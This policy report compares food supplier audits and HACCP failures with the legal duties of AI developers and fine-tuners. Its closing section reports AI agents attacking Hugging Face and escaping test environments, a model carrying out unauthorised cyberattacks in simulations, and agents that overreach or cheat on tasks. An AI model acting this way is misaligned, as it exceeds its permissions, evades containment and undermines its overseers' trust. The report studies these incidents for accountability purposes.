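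Aviation regulation follows the hazard more closely. According to Williams and colleagues, regulators classify changes to an aircraft as minor or major by their effect on properties such as its weight, balance and structural strength. A company that adds winglets to save fuel needs a certificate for the change, however little work it took. But an engineer can calculate much of that effect, while a fine-tuner has to test for changes in behaviour and may miss some.

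The one-third rule is therefore a workable way to decide who must write documentation for a new model, but a poor way to decide who must check for new faults. It has a measurable limit, as a critical control point should, but what it measures doesn't show how large the hazard is, just as the time milk spends in a dairy doesn't show whether the milk is safe.

Duties may be divided differently when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's servers. The guidelines leave open who then counts as the modifier, but mention control over the weights as an important factor. If the developer counts as the modifier, it keeps its duties for the changed model. That would make sense for faults the developer can detect inside the model, but less sense for faults that appear only in hospital notes, which the developer may never see.

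### Three policies for modified models

Williams and colleagues describe three broad policies for the risks of modifying foundation models. Governments could regulate the modifiers, require the original developers to limit those risks, or rely on voluntary guidance and liability. Governments can also combine these policies.

Governments that regulate modifiers can require them to register, test the modified model, restore any safeguards they have weakened and report incidents. A regulator could then act directly against a firm that made a dangerous change. But there are thousands of modifiers, many of them small, and some can't see enough of the original model to test it properly. If a rule covers them all, small firms may leave the market or ignore the rule, and the regulator may have too few staff to notice.

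Regulating the original developers would keep the number of regulated firms low. A developer could screen customers before letting them fine-tune, watch for dangerous training data and withdraw access from those who break the rules. It could also leave a safety margin for likely modifications when testing the model. EU law already makes sellers of certain bomb-making chemicals check that buyers have a legitimate reason to want them.

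Many of these measures are impractical for open weights. A developer might also forbid useful modifications to protect itself, or store its customers' conversations to prove that it monitored them. Williams and colleagues also describe a loophole. If the law barred a developer from training on certain data but did not cover modifiers, the developer could set up a subsidiary to do that training.

Guidance and liability leave firms the most freedom. Guidance is quick to issue and lets a government test a requirement before making it compulsory. Liability can cover harms that regulators did not anticipate. But careless firms can ignore guidance, and a patient suing over a letter that omitted an allergy would struggle to prove which company's change caused the omission. Contracts can also shift the cost of liability to a firm that had little control over the fault.

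Williams and colleagues recommend that governments start with guidance and, when developers become subject to regulation, require them to account for modifications. Governments should then watch for harm from modified models and add targeted duties for modifiers if needed. This order makes sense for dangerous capabilities, because a developer that hosts its own model can stop many bad modifications. For faults such as unreliable medical letters, however, the firm best placed to run the tests has no duty to run them until enough harm has occurred to justify a new rule.

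### A proposed test for covering modifiers

For the last step, Williams and colleagues sketch a test that looks beyond computation. A modifier would have duties if its original model was already subject to regulation and either of these was true:

- The modifier intentionally or knowingly altered the safeguards in a significant way.
- It had other reason to believe that its modification could create unacceptable risk.

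Regulators could specify what counts as a reason, such as a warning from the original developer, a marked improvement at tasks used in high-risk fields, or a large amount of computation. The suggested starting point for computation is 10% of the threshold at which the law covers the original developer. Under the EU's threshold for systemic risk, that would be 10^24 operations, however large the original model. If that model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, the Commission's one-third rule would set a limit 100 times higher.

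A modifier that met the test would have to register and describe the change. It would also have to show either that the change did not raise risk to an unacceptable level or that new safeguards had dealt with that risk. The test would cover someone who used a small dataset to remove the refusals from a powerful open model, which is a clear improvement on the one-third rule.

The authors acknowledge that a modifier may not know how much computation it has used, and that the test relies on the modifier's own judgement of risk. The word "knowingly" causes a more serious problem when faults are accidental. A medical-software firm that weakens a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmless letters, and never checks, has not done so knowingly, so it avoids a duty that a more careful firm would take on by testing its model and finding the damage. The Berkeley guidance discussed earlier avoids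 this problem by counting what a firm had the opportunity to find out as well as what it knows.

Developers' warnings could also make the test too broad. If a developer warned every customer that any fine-tuning might create unacceptable risk, every customer would have a reason to believe it. To avoid this, the developer would have to name the kind of change and the risk, much as the mill has to name *Salmonella*. A criminal would not register under any version of the test, though the authorities could at least punish them for not registering.

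One possible fix is to require any firm that fine-tunes a regulated model and supplies the result to others to run a short test before and after fine-tuning. Only firms whose tests showed a serious change would take on the full duties. Hobbyists would still find this a burden, so model hubs or developers would need to provide a standard automated test.

### US laws for the largest developers

California and New York take a narrower approach than the EU. California's SB 53 is in force. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

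| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Firms with the main duties | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | Essentially the same |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework; report to a new state office |
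| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

Both laws focus on catastrophic risks. California's definition includes a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's governance framework defines severe risk in much the same way. Developers largely write their own frameworks, and the state can penalise them for not following what they publish, so the vague thresholds that Stelling and colleagues often found in such frameworks are hard to enforce.

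The computing threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be subject to the duties in Article 55 in Europe but not to either state law. California imposes some lighter duties, including reports on new models, on developers that pass the computing threshold but have less revenue.

These laws leave out almost everyone else in the chain. California counts computation used for fine-tuning, but a firm becomes a frontier developer only if it uses, or intends to use, enough computation itself. A fine-tuner that uses 10^20 operations on someone else's frontier model has no duties under the law. The hospital, the photo company, a model hub, and a cloud provider that only hosts another company's model have none either. Other laws, such as those on negligence and medical devices, can still apply to them.

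Federal commitments, such as the White House accord of September 2026, are voluntary and cover a few large companies. One federal statute, the Take It Down Act, does deal with misuse. It requires online platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. This duty applies at the last stage of the chain, after someone has made and posted the image.

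### Legal duties and practical control

Reed and colleagues draw on earlier legal scholarship to argue that accountability works only if the responsible party knows about a risk and has the power to control it. For each hazard, the next table compares the firms best placed to control it, according to the five-part test, with those that have a specific legal duty to do so.

| Hazard | Best placed to control it | Duty under the EU's AI Act | Duty in California and New York |
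|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability, hosted model | Whoever runs the safeguards and holds the weights | Developer, under Article 55 | Largest developers |
| Dangerous capability, open weights | Developer, by deciding whether to publish | Developer, under Article 55 | Largest developers |
| Fault inherited from the original model | Developer, by selecting data and testing | Developer, mainly through documentation | Largest developers, for catastrophic risks only |
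| Fault introduced by fine-tuning | Fine-tuner, by repeat testing | Fine-tuner, if it passes the one-third threshold or, once the rules apply, supplies a high-risk system | None for ordinary fine-tuners |
| Sexual images without consent | Whoever runs the model's servers | Provider of the image system; a deployer only if it sets out to make such images | None in these two laws |
| Harmful actions by an agent | Deployer, through permissions and independent approval | Deployer, for high-risk systems once the rules apply | None |
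| Long cyberattack campaign | Host that can see activity across accounts | Developer, under Article 55 | Largest developers, for catastrophic risks only |

The law matches duties to control most closely for dangerous capabilities, where the developer trains the model, decides how to release it and has the clearest legal duties. Even here, the laws don't set a general numerical limit on the risk that may remain. They also place few duties on a separate cloud provider, so the developer has to bind that provider by contract.

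The developer's duty can influence its decision to publish open weights, but a stranger who later makes the model more dangerous with a small fine-tune will probably not count as a model provider. If the stranger uploads only the weights and not a finished product, the rules for AI systems may not apply either.

Requiring developers to supply documentation is a reasonable way to address inherited faults, but the EU exempts many open models without systemic risk. It does so partly because open models help research and growth, and because anyone can examine their weights. Examining the weights, however, is little help with a poisoned dataset. Developers of exempt models must still publish a summary of their training content, which is much less useful than a full provenance record.

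The gap is widest for faults introduced by fine-tuning. The medical-software firm is far below the one-third threshold, and if its product is not high-risk, the AI Act does not require it to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. The developer can't fill the gap because it doesn't know what a good letter from that hospital looks like. The hospital could fill it by refusing to buy the software without the test results.

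The EU's new ban on AI systems that make sexual images comes closer to the control analysis. The amended Act bans systems designed to make such images, as well as systems that predictably make them and whose providers lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. The EU lists possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, filtering outputs and detecting abuse, and expects providers to allow for foreseeable attempts to get round them. xAI could therefore not rely on blaming its users.

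Duties are harder to divide between the photo company and the host of the image model it rents. The company sells the app under its own name, so the ban applies to it as a system provider, while the host may supply only a model. The company is legally responsible for adequate safeguards, but the host is better able to build and run the filter. The company should require the filter in its contract and test it, as a biscuit maker does with its dairy supplier.

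The ban is also narrower than the misuse seen on Grok. It covers realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. It does not cover partly nude images that show neither, so it often would not apply to a picture that puts a stranger in a bikini. A company that screens only for what the ban covers would leave many victims unprotected.

Agents fit the roles least well. Gardhouse and colleagues find that most agents count as AI systems but are not necessarily high-risk. If a hospital gave an agent access to its email and patient records, Article 26 would apply only if the agent's intended use made it high-risk. Otherwise, privacy law would still restrict how the agent used the records, but no AI-specific duty would require a person to approve letters before the agent sent them.

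Reed and colleagues would keep the organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible, but give other firms duties based on how much they contribute to the risk, what they know and how far they can prevent harm. The hospital can already divide duties this way in its contracts, but it would still have to check that the software firm and the developer kept their promises.

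## Where checks on food suppliers worked and where they failed

A hospital that relies on a software firm's promise has to check whether the firm keeps it. Food companies have had to check their suppliers this way for decades, and government researchers and congressional investigators have documented some of the results.

The best measurements show how contamination and illness changed after US regulators required meat, poultry and juice producers to adopt HACCP. Researchers know much less about whether buyers can tell a safe supplier from a dangerous one, and most of the evidence comes from outbreaks, where a check had already failed.

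### Meat and poultry

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which regulates meat and poultry, published its HACCP rule in 1996, and plants adopted it in stages from January 1998 to January 2000. Two USDA researchers, Michael Williams and Eric Ebel, modelled its effect on *Salmonella* in chicken. The share of contaminated carcasses fell by 56% between 1995 and 2000. NCC Washington Report (2012), a chicken industry newsletter, gives their estimate that this prevented at least 190,000 illnesses in 2000 compared with 1995. Food Safety News' *HACCP Credited for Reducing Salmonella Cases from Chicken* (2012) applies the same figure to the whole period from 1996 to 2000, which would make the yearly benefit much smaller. Contamination fell by another 13% by 2007, but the effect on illness was not statistically significant.

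Other products improved too, though by less. In USDA tests, the share of samples with *Salmonella* fell from 8.7% to 6.5% for pig carcasses, from 7.5% to 4.8% for ground beef, and from 49.9% to 36.4% for ground turkey. More than a third of the turkey samples were still contaminated, which is not surprising for a process without a kill step.

These figures compare an industry before and after the rule, so they can't separate the rule's effect from the effects of other changes. *Changes in Salmonella Contamination in Meat and Poultry* (Williams, Ebel and colleagues, 2020) reviewed over 650,000 samples taken from 2000 to 2018. *Salmonella* became less common overall, but not steadily or in every product, and the data were not enough to identify the causes. Food Safety Magazine reports a 75% fall in contaminated chicken parts after USDA set a standard for them. The department had predicted a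 much smaller fall, and suspected that retailers' own safety requirements and better animal husbandry had contributed.

Cleaner chicken has not clearly led to fewer sick people. Food Safety Magazine's *A critical look at reducing the risk of Salmonella from poultry* reports that the incidence of salmonellosis has not declined, perhaps because Americans now eat more poultry and also catch *Salmonella* from other foods. *Trends in foodborne outbreaks and outbreak-associated illnesses using a Bayesian trend model* (Bazaco, Batz and colleagues, 2026) compares 2014–2018 with 1998–2003. In the later period, there were about five fewer *E. coli* O157 outbreaks from meat per year. *Salmonella* outbreaks from meat and poultry did not increase, but they involved about 318 more known illnesses per year. Some of that rise may be due to genome sequencing, which lets investigators connect more cases to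 the same source. Many plants were already adopting HACCP when the earlier period began, so the comparison would miss much of any early benefit.

The law treats the two bacteria differently. In 1994 USDA declared *E. coli* O157 an adulterant in raw ground beef, so a company can't legally sell ground beef that contains it. The department instead set a tolerance for *Salmonella*, under which a chicken plant passed if no more than 12 of 51 samples were positive. The test was meant to keep the contamination rate below 20%, but with so few samples, a plant with a true rate of 30% would still pass about one time in five.

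USDA also had trouble acting against plants that failed *Salmonella* tests. Supreme Beef, a Texas company that ground meat, failed them repeatedly, and the department tried to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed the plant. In 2001 a federal appeals court sided with the company, partly because the bacteria could have been in the meat when it arrived. CFA (2015), a report by the Consumer Federation of America, describes how the case weakened the department's power to enforce its rule. The FDA had taken the opposite position on juice that year, when it told processors that the source of a hazard did not matter.

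Publicity was a partial substitute for closing plants. Ollinger and Bovay (2015), in *Food-safety test performance and public disclosure*, found that *Salmonella* levels fell substantially between 2008 and 2010 after USDA published the names of chicken plants with mediocre or poor results. A supermarket could then look up a supplier's record without paying for an audit or asking the supplier's permission.

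### Juice

Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP*, estimate that the juice rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year. They used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in a group affected by the rule with the change in an unaffected group. This is better than a before-and-after comparison, but it assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the rule.

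The estimate is surprisingly large compared with the number of reported cases. In *Juice-Associated Outbreaks of Human Illness in the United States, 1995 through 2005*, Vojdani, Beuchat and Tauxe (2008) counted 21 outbreaks with 1,366 illnesses in eleven years, or about 124 illnesses a year. They left out lemonade, punch and other drinks in which juice is one of several ingredients, whereas Minor and Parrett studied juice-bearing products more broadly. A difference-in-differences estimate can also exceed the observed fall in illness if illness in the comparison group was rising. Even so, the gap is a reason to be cautious about the size of the benefit.

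| Period | Outbreaks a year | Average illnesses per outbreak | Illnesses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–1998, before the rule | 2.0 | 24 | about 48 |
| 1999–2001, with warning labels on untreated juice | 2.3 | 90 | about 210 |
| 2002–2005, as the HACCP rule took effect | 1.5 | 91 | about 136 |

Outbreaks became rarer after the rule, but the numbers are small. If outbreaks had continued at their average rate for 1995–2001, there would have been about a 25% chance of six or fewer in the next four years.

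The details of those six outbreaks are more informative than the totals:

| Juice | People ill | Position under the HACCP rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cider that campers made for themselves, 2002 | 3 | Outside the rule |
| Ohio cider treated with ozone, 2003 | 144 | Broke the rule, because the treatment was too weak |
| Apple juice at an Ohio school, 2003 | 10 | Met the rule; contamination probably happened in the classroom |
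| Cider sold directly by a New York orchard, 2004 | 213 | Exempt as a retailer |
| Unpasteurised orange juice sold in several states, 2005 | 152 | Broke the rule, because the plant did not follow its plan |
| Mixed juice at an Illinois school, 2005 | 21 | Covered, but compliance unknown |

Juice makers that were not covered by the rule or broke it accounted for 512 of the 543 illnesses. The five-log treatment therefore seems to work well where producers carry it out. The orange juice plant had a validated HACCP plan, but FDA inspectors found that the plant was not following it. A customer who asked only to see the plan would have missed the problem.

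Buyers can try to close this gap between plan and practice by writing safety requirements into their contracts. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Weighing Incentives for Food Safety in Meat and Poultry* found better equipment, testing, sanitation and operating procedures in plants whose buyers did this. This is some of the best available evidence that customer pressure works, though demanding buyers may also choose plants that were already careful, and better procedures do not necessarily mean fewer illnesses.

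### The Peanut Corporation of America

In 2008 and 2009, *Salmonella* from the Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) made 691 people ill in 46 states and Canada, and nine died. PCA sold peanut butter and paste to other manufacturers, so the contamination spread to their products. Powell, Erdozain and colleagues (2013), in *Audits and inspections are never enough*, put the recall at over 3,900 products from more than 350 companies.

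Kellogg, a PCA customer, required an audit of PCA's plant in Blakely, Georgia. Quality Assurance Magazine's *Kellogg Scrutinizes Food Suppliers Due to Peanut Recall* reports that the auditor, whom PCA paid, rated the plant "superior" in 2007 and 2008. The auditor worked for AIB, a large private inspection company that began as the American Institute of Baking.

Nestlé had sent its own staff to PCA's plants in Blakely in 2002 and Plainview, Texas, in 2006. According to Food Engineering's *Congressional hearings put food processors in the hot seat* (2009), the staff found rampant rodent infestation and a lack of monitoring for pathogens, and judged neither plant suitable.

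| | AIB's 2008 audit | Nestlé's audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose and paid the auditor | PCA | Nestlé |
| Typical cost | About $1,000 | About $1,800 |
| Scope | Standard check of manufacturing practices | Whether the plant was fit to supply Nestlé's confectionery and snacks |
| Expertise | A specialist in fresh produce who did not know that peanuts could carry *Salmonella* | Nestlé's own auditors |
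| Test results | The report did not mention contamination with microbes | The auditors counted the lack of pathogen monitoring against PCA |
| Result | "Superior" | Rejected |

Nestlé's approach cost about $800 more per audit. Kellogg estimated that the recall cost it $65–70 million, enough to pay for more than 36,000 audits at Nestlé's price. Kellogg then began auditing its suppliers of high-risk ingredients itself.

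The comparison is somewhat unfair to AIB. Nestlé saw the Blakely plant six years before the 2008 audit, and the plant may have changed. AIB's report did mention open containers and gaps that needed cleaning and sealing. Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information* (2009) quotes AIB's president as saying that another auditor also gave PCA a glowing report in 2008. He also objected to the use of a friendly email in which an AIB auditor told the plant manager that they needed to get the plant ready. Bart Stupak, who chaired the House subcommittee that investigated the outbreak, had linked this email to the "superior" rating, but the auditor sent it in December 2008, nine months after the rating. AIB said the email concerned an audit planned for March 2009, which fits the dates. However, PCA did know in advance when the auditor was coming in 2008.

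Stupak called it an "obvious and inherent conflict of interest" for an auditor to work for the supplier it evaluates (Medical Xpress, 2009). An auditor who fails a client risks losing the next contract. AIB had a further commercial link to the companies it audited. It sold training to food companies, and some PCA employees had attended, according to Marler Clark's *Food safety problems slip past private inspectors*.

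But payment can't be the whole explanation, because inspectors whom PCA did not pay also missed the problem. State of Georgia (2008) records a routine inspection of the Blakely plant on 10 June 2008, three months after AIB's visit, in which the inspectors asked only for voluntary correction. Powell and colleagues report that state inspectors found only minor problems.

The most important evidence was in PCA's files. PCA received at least a dozen positive *Salmonella* tests in 2007 and 2008, according to a statement by Stupak published in SooToday. It did not tell its customers or the FDA. Stupak's subcommittee fairly asked why none of the three companies at the hearing had requested the positive results, but a request might not have helped. PCA's president, Stewart Parnell, told one customer in January 2009 that he knew of no *Salmonella* problem, and his emails later showed that he did.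 In 2015 a federal court sentenced him to 28 years in prison.

A buyer can avoid depending on the supplier's honesty by testing deliveries itself or having the laboratory send it the results directly. Nestlé took a simpler approach and refused to buy from a plant with inadequate monitoring, because a plant that rarely tests for *Salmonella* will have few positive results to conceal.

Nestlé protected itself by refusing to buy from PCA, but this did little for anyone else. *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (CIDRAP News, 2009) reports that Congress revealed the two audits in March 2009, after hundreds of people had fallen ill. If PCA's other customers had known earlier that a major food company had twice turned it down, some would probably have looked at PCA more closely.

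### Jensen Farms

In 2011 cantaloupes from Jensen Farms, a family business in Colorado, caused a *Listeria* outbreak. Of the 147 people known to have fallen ill, 33 died. FDA investigators found pools of water on the packing house floor and equipment that was hard to clean, some of which had been used for potatoes. The farm also put warm melons into cold storage without cooling them first, which can cause moisture to form on the rind and help *Listeria* grow.

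In late July, days before the first known illness, an auditor scored the packing house at 96% and rated it "superior". The auditor worked for a subcontractor of Primus Labs, a private audit company. The House Energy and Commerce Committee investigated the audit and published its findings in January 2012.

The committee found that the farm had changed its washing system that year and stopped adding an antimicrobial to the water. The auditor noted this but deducted no points. FDA guidance recommended stronger precautions but was not binding, and the auditors measured the farm against ordinary industry practice. The farm also knew when the auditor would come.

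Hidden data mattered much less here than at PCA, since the auditor saw the washing system and recorded the missing antimicrobial. The standard was at fault because it let a farm score 96% without an antimicrobial. Powell and colleagues add that earlier research on melons had focused on *Salmonella*, so industry standards may not have adequately covered *Listeria*.

In HACCP terms, the cantaloupe audit was verification without validation. Filling out the form more carefully could not have made up for a standard that did not control *Listeria*. Federal law had no better standard at the time, as the FDA did not issue its first binding safety standards for growing and packing fruit and vegetables until November 2015.

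### Lead in applesauce

In 2023, lead in pouches of cinnamon apple puree and applesauce poisoned young children. GAO's *Food Safety* (2026) reports that health authorities identified 566 children with raised blood lead levels in 44 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. Some samples contained 200 times more lead than the law allows.

The lead came from the cinnamon, and the FDA and the Ecuadorian authorities followed it back through several companies:

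1. WanaBana sold the best-known brand of pouches in the United States.
2. Austrofoods made the pouches in Ecuador.
3. Negasmart, another company in Ecuador, supplied Austrofoods with ground cinnamon.
4. A separate Ecuadorian processor had ground the cinnamon from imported sticks. The authorities there considered this the most likely point of contamination.

The FDA also found chromium in the cinnamon, which suggested that someone had added lead chromate, a yellow pigment that can improve the colour of a spice. US food law requires manufacturers to consider hazards that people introduce for economic gain, so this possibility was foreseeable.

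An importer verifies its foreign supplier, in this case the maker of the pouches. The grinder was two companies further back and did not ship to the United States itself. The FDA said it had limited authority over such companies. Checks can reach a distant supplier only if every company in between checks its own supplier, and here the importer had to rely on companies in another country for most of those checks.

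Testing could have made up for the distance. Sampling is bad at finding one contaminated milk carton in a thousand, but mixing ground cinnamon into a batch of puree spreads the lead much more evenly. When lead is that widespread and 200 times over the limit, a laboratory is likely to find it in the first sample from an affected batch. The company that made the pouches was best placed to test, since it could check the cinnamon on arrival or the puree before packing. Lead survives cooking, so no later step could have removed it.

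No company's test stopped the pouches before they reached shops. Health officials in North Carolina found high levels of lead in children's blood and traced the lead to the pouches.

A similar failure had already occurred in 2007, when a *Salmonella* outbreak sickened people who had eaten Veggie Booty, a snack food. Powell and colleagues report that AIB had rated the manufacturing plant "excellent", but its audit did not cover the plant's ingredient suppliers.

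### ByHeart infant formula

In November 2025 the US company ByHeart recalled all its infant formula after health authorities linked it to an outbreak of infant botulism. In this disease, spores of *Clostridium botulinum* grow in a baby's gut and produce a toxin that causes paralysis. Investigators examined the formula's milk powder as a possible source.

Responsibility for controlling botulism spores in milk powder is harder to assign than it was for the peanuts or the cinnamon. Ordinary pasteurisation kills *Salmonella* but not botulism spores, which can also survive drying. A dairy could therefore follow a sound HACCP plan for ordinary milk powder and still deliver some spores. Healthy adults can usually swallow a few without harm, but the spores can make babies ill, which is why doctors warn parents not to give babies honey.

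The dairy might argue that its powder was suitable for most foods and that a company making formula should know what babies can't tolerate. The formula maker might reply that the spores were in the powder when it arrived and that it had no practical way to kill them without spoiling the product. Both arguments can be correct, in which case the last answer in the Codex decision tree applies, and somebody has to change the ingredient, the process or the product.

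The formula maker should take the lead in controlling spores because it knows babies will eat the powder. It can set a spore limit in its purchase contract, require the dairy to test for spores, and repeat some of the tests itself. Without such a contract, each company could pass its own audit even though neither controlled the spores.

This reasoning applies only if the spores come from an ingredient. A formula factory would be responsible for contamination inside its own plant, just as a dairy is responsible for *Listeria* on a dirty filling machine.

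### What public inspectors can cover

Government inspectors have an advantage over private auditors because suppliers do not choose them, and FDA inspectors usually arrive at US plants unannounced. But there are too few of them to make up for weak private checks. GAO's *FDA Food Safety Inspections* gives averages for fiscal years 2018 to 2023:

| | US facilities | Foreign facilities |
|---|---|---|
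| Number subject to inspection | About 75,000 | About 125,000 |
| Inspections a year | 8,353 | 917 |
| Target | High-risk plants every three years, others every five | 19,200 a year |
| Notice | Unannounced | Usually announced |

At this rate, it would take the FDA about 136 years to visit every foreign facility once. FDA officials told GAO that the target of 19,200 foreign inspections a year was unrealistic. At an average of $38,700 per inspection, meeting that target would cost about $743 million a year.

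The FDA nearly met its domestic targets in 2018 and 2019 but fell far behind during the pandemic. In fiscal year 2021, it missed the deadline for 49% of the high-risk plants due for inspection and nearly 74% of the others. These figures somewhat overstate the FDA's performance, because almost a third of the domestic inspections it counted were only attempts, such as when an inspector found the plant closed for the day or out of business. The inspector learns nothing about the food on such a visit, though it helps the FDA keep its list of plants up to date.

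The FDA has also not finished setting up the system that Congress ordered in 2011. In its January 2026 report, GAO found that the agency had fully completed 41 of 46 requirements. Three of the five unfinished ones bear directly on supplier checks:

- The FDA has not finalised its guidance on preventive controls for human food. It began to publish draft chapters in 2016, and some are still missing.
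- Its advice to farmers on growing and harvesting fresh produce is more than 25 years old. The law required an update by January 2012.
- It does not expect to finish its system for tracing food until July 2028, the same month to which it has proposed delaying companies' new record-keeping duties.

Of the 17 industry, consumer and regulatory groups that GAO interviewed, 13 wanted more guidance. One said that companies hesitate to pay for technology or training when they don't know what the FDA expects.

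The FDA does not know how well its new rules prevent illness. It mostly tracks compliance with three of the nine main rules. For example, it records whether a plant has a written food safety plan. Most plants have one, but so did the orange juice plant in the 2005 outbreak, so the share of plants with a plan is a poor measure of safety. In 2024 the FDA created an office to help measure results, but the office no longer existed by May 2025.

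### Audits as snapshots

Powell and colleagues argue that an audit is a snapshot of a small fraction of a company's production, but that buyers often treat it as full verification of the process and the product. If PCA's dozen positive tests came from separate days over two years, or about 500 working days, an auditor visiting on a random day would have had about a 2% chance of arriving on one of them. The complete laboratory records for both years would have shown the auditor all twelve positives.

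So better access to records would help more than longer visits, though the PCA case shows that auditors also need a way to confirm that the records are complete. Even a well-informed auditor may find little if the buyer wants only a certificate. Companies often pick the cheapest audit quote, which usually means the least time on site. Buyers often don't read the report closely, and the auditor has neither the power to close the plant nor a duty to warn regulators.

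Scores may not be a good measure of danger either. Powell and colleagues cite a study of more than 160,000 restaurant inspections in Tennessee, which found no difference in scores between restaurants linked to outbreaks and other restaurants. They also describe an Iowa egg producer that AIB had rated "superior" before a 2010 outbreak that made about 2,000 people ill and led to the recall of 500 million eggs.

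These examples show that audits can fail badly, but not how often they do. Large retailers insist on audits, so nearly every large supplier has passed one, and most outbreaks at large suppliers will involve a company with a good certificate. To judge audits fairly, researchers would also have to count the dangerous suppliers that buyers rejected, or that improved, because of an audit. Buyers rarely publish such cases, and Nestlé's became public only because Congress was investigating PCA. When Powell and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of no study that compared food audit scores with outbreaks.

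Powell and colleagues would keep audits, which they think can help a buyer that reads the report, understands the hazard and acts on the findings. A company that wants to improve can also use an audit to find its weaknesses, and a large buyer such as Walmart can demand a stricter standard than the law requires. Defenders of private auditing add that it provides many more checks than the government could, at no direct cost to taxpayers. This is a serious argument, given that there are only 917 foreign inspections a year.

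Nestlé's rejection of PCA supports this defence, because an audit gave it enough information to make the right decision. Kellogg also had an audit, but it relied on a rating from an auditor who did not know the product's main hazard. A buyer would do better still to combine its own audit with tests of the ingredient. An auditor can see rats in a warehouse even if the batch tested is clean, while a laboratory can find lead in cinnamon that an auditor would miss in a spotless factory.

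### Five kinds of failure

Most of these cases had more than one cause. The table lists the clearest example of each kind of failure and a check that would have been more likely to prevent it.

| Failure | Clearest example | What happened | Better check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised hazard | Jensen Farms | The audit standard gave no weight to the missing antimicrobial | Validate the standard for each hazard before using it |
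| Conflict of interest | PCA | The supplier chose and paid its auditor | The buyer chooses and pays |
| Hidden data | PCA | The supplier kept its positive tests to itself | The laboratory reports to the buyer, or the buyer runs its own tests |
| Distant supplier | Applesauce | Lead entered the cinnamon at a company the importer did not deal with | Test the ingredient on arrival and the finished food |
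| Weak public enforcement | Supreme Beef | USDA could measure contamination but could not close a plant for failing the standard | Give the regulator power to act on test results |

Jensen Farms also paid for its own audit, which may have made the auditor more lenient. But an independent auditor using the same form could have given the same score. At PCA, the auditor didn't know about peanuts and failed to recognise a hazard that others in the industry knew about. That is easier to fix than a gap in the science, because the buyer can insist on an auditor who knows the product.

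Public enforcement was weak in most of the cases, though for varying reasons. Georgia's inspectors visited PCA but did not find the contamination. The FDA had little authority over the cinnamon grinder and could offer only advice on cantaloupes. More inspections would have helped most at PCA, provided the inspectors had asked for the laboratory results.

The ByHeart case does not belong in the table without firm evidence of where the spores entered. If they came in the milk powder and neither company's plan covered them, they would count as an unrecognised hazard, even though scientists have known for decades that these spores can harm babies. If both companies knew of the danger and each left it to the other, the case would count as a failure to assign responsibility, which better audits of either company would not have solved.

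Testing by the buyer is the most widely useful remedy in the table. It works even when the auditor is biased, the supplier is dishonest or the supply chain is long, because the lead or bacteria are in the food even if the paperwork is false. It works less well when contamination is rare or uneven, as *Salmonella* in peanut paste can be. The buyer then also needs to check the supplier's records and visit the plant. Testing works worst against an unrecognised hazard. A laboratory that tests cinnamon only for *Salmonella* will not find lead, just as a software firm that tests only a model's medical knowledge will not find a backdoor.

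## How a buyer can check a model supplier's safety claims

A biscuit maker can audit the dairy that supplies its milk powder, test the powder or read the dairy's records. A firm that buys access to a model can do a version of each check, but usually learns less.

| Food check | Counterpart for a model | What a buyer can obtain today | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onsite audit | Outside evaluation of the model and the developer's controls | Published results from public institutes and private evaluators | The developer largely decides what evaluators see beyond the model's answers |
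| Sampling | Behavioural tests, which give the model tasks and check what it does | Its own tests on any model it can use, and public test results | Tests often miss rare failures and unusual users |
| Record review | Review of training and incident records | System cards, some summaries of training content, and whatever the contract adds | The developer selects what to disclose |

### System cards, contracts and outside evaluations

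A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe the model's abilities, testing and known faults. It is free, and it covers hazards that a hospital could never test, such as the model helping someone make pathogens. But most public data on model safety comes from the developers' own evaluations, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The medical-software firm can still use the card to find gaps. For example, the developer may have tested medical questions only in English, while some of the hospital's letters are in Spanish.

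The software firm could fill some of the gaps through its contract with the developer, by asking for prompt notice of incidents and copies of outside evaluators' reports. A large hospital group might get such terms, but a small software firm will usually have to accept the developer's standard contract or choose another supplier. The hospital has more influence over the software firm, because each of the firm's fifty hospital customers is worth keeping.

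Outside evaluations can reveal things that a customer would struggle to find. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test the institute ran before OpenAI released the model. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. The institute had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, so the results show what the model attempts, not how often an attack would succeed against a customer's safeguards. The institute published the results on 28 September, more than three weeks after the public release and too late for buyers who adopted the model on the first day.

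Reviewing records is harder still. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, outside investigators examined what the agents had written. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the investigators had six days to review more than 70,000 messages and files, or nearly 12,000 a day, plus 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. They concentrated on one week in July, although OpenAI has said its teams noticed agents breaking out of test environments as early as May. An ordinary customer can expect to see far less than these investigators did.

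Buyers can also look at incidents that other users have made public. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents and rates 121 of them as severe. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many uses they came from, so buyers can't use them to tell which supplier is safer. They are more useful for getting ideas for tests. For example, about 43% involve overeager agents, while only 6% involve agents that cheat on a task.

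### What a thousand clean tests prove

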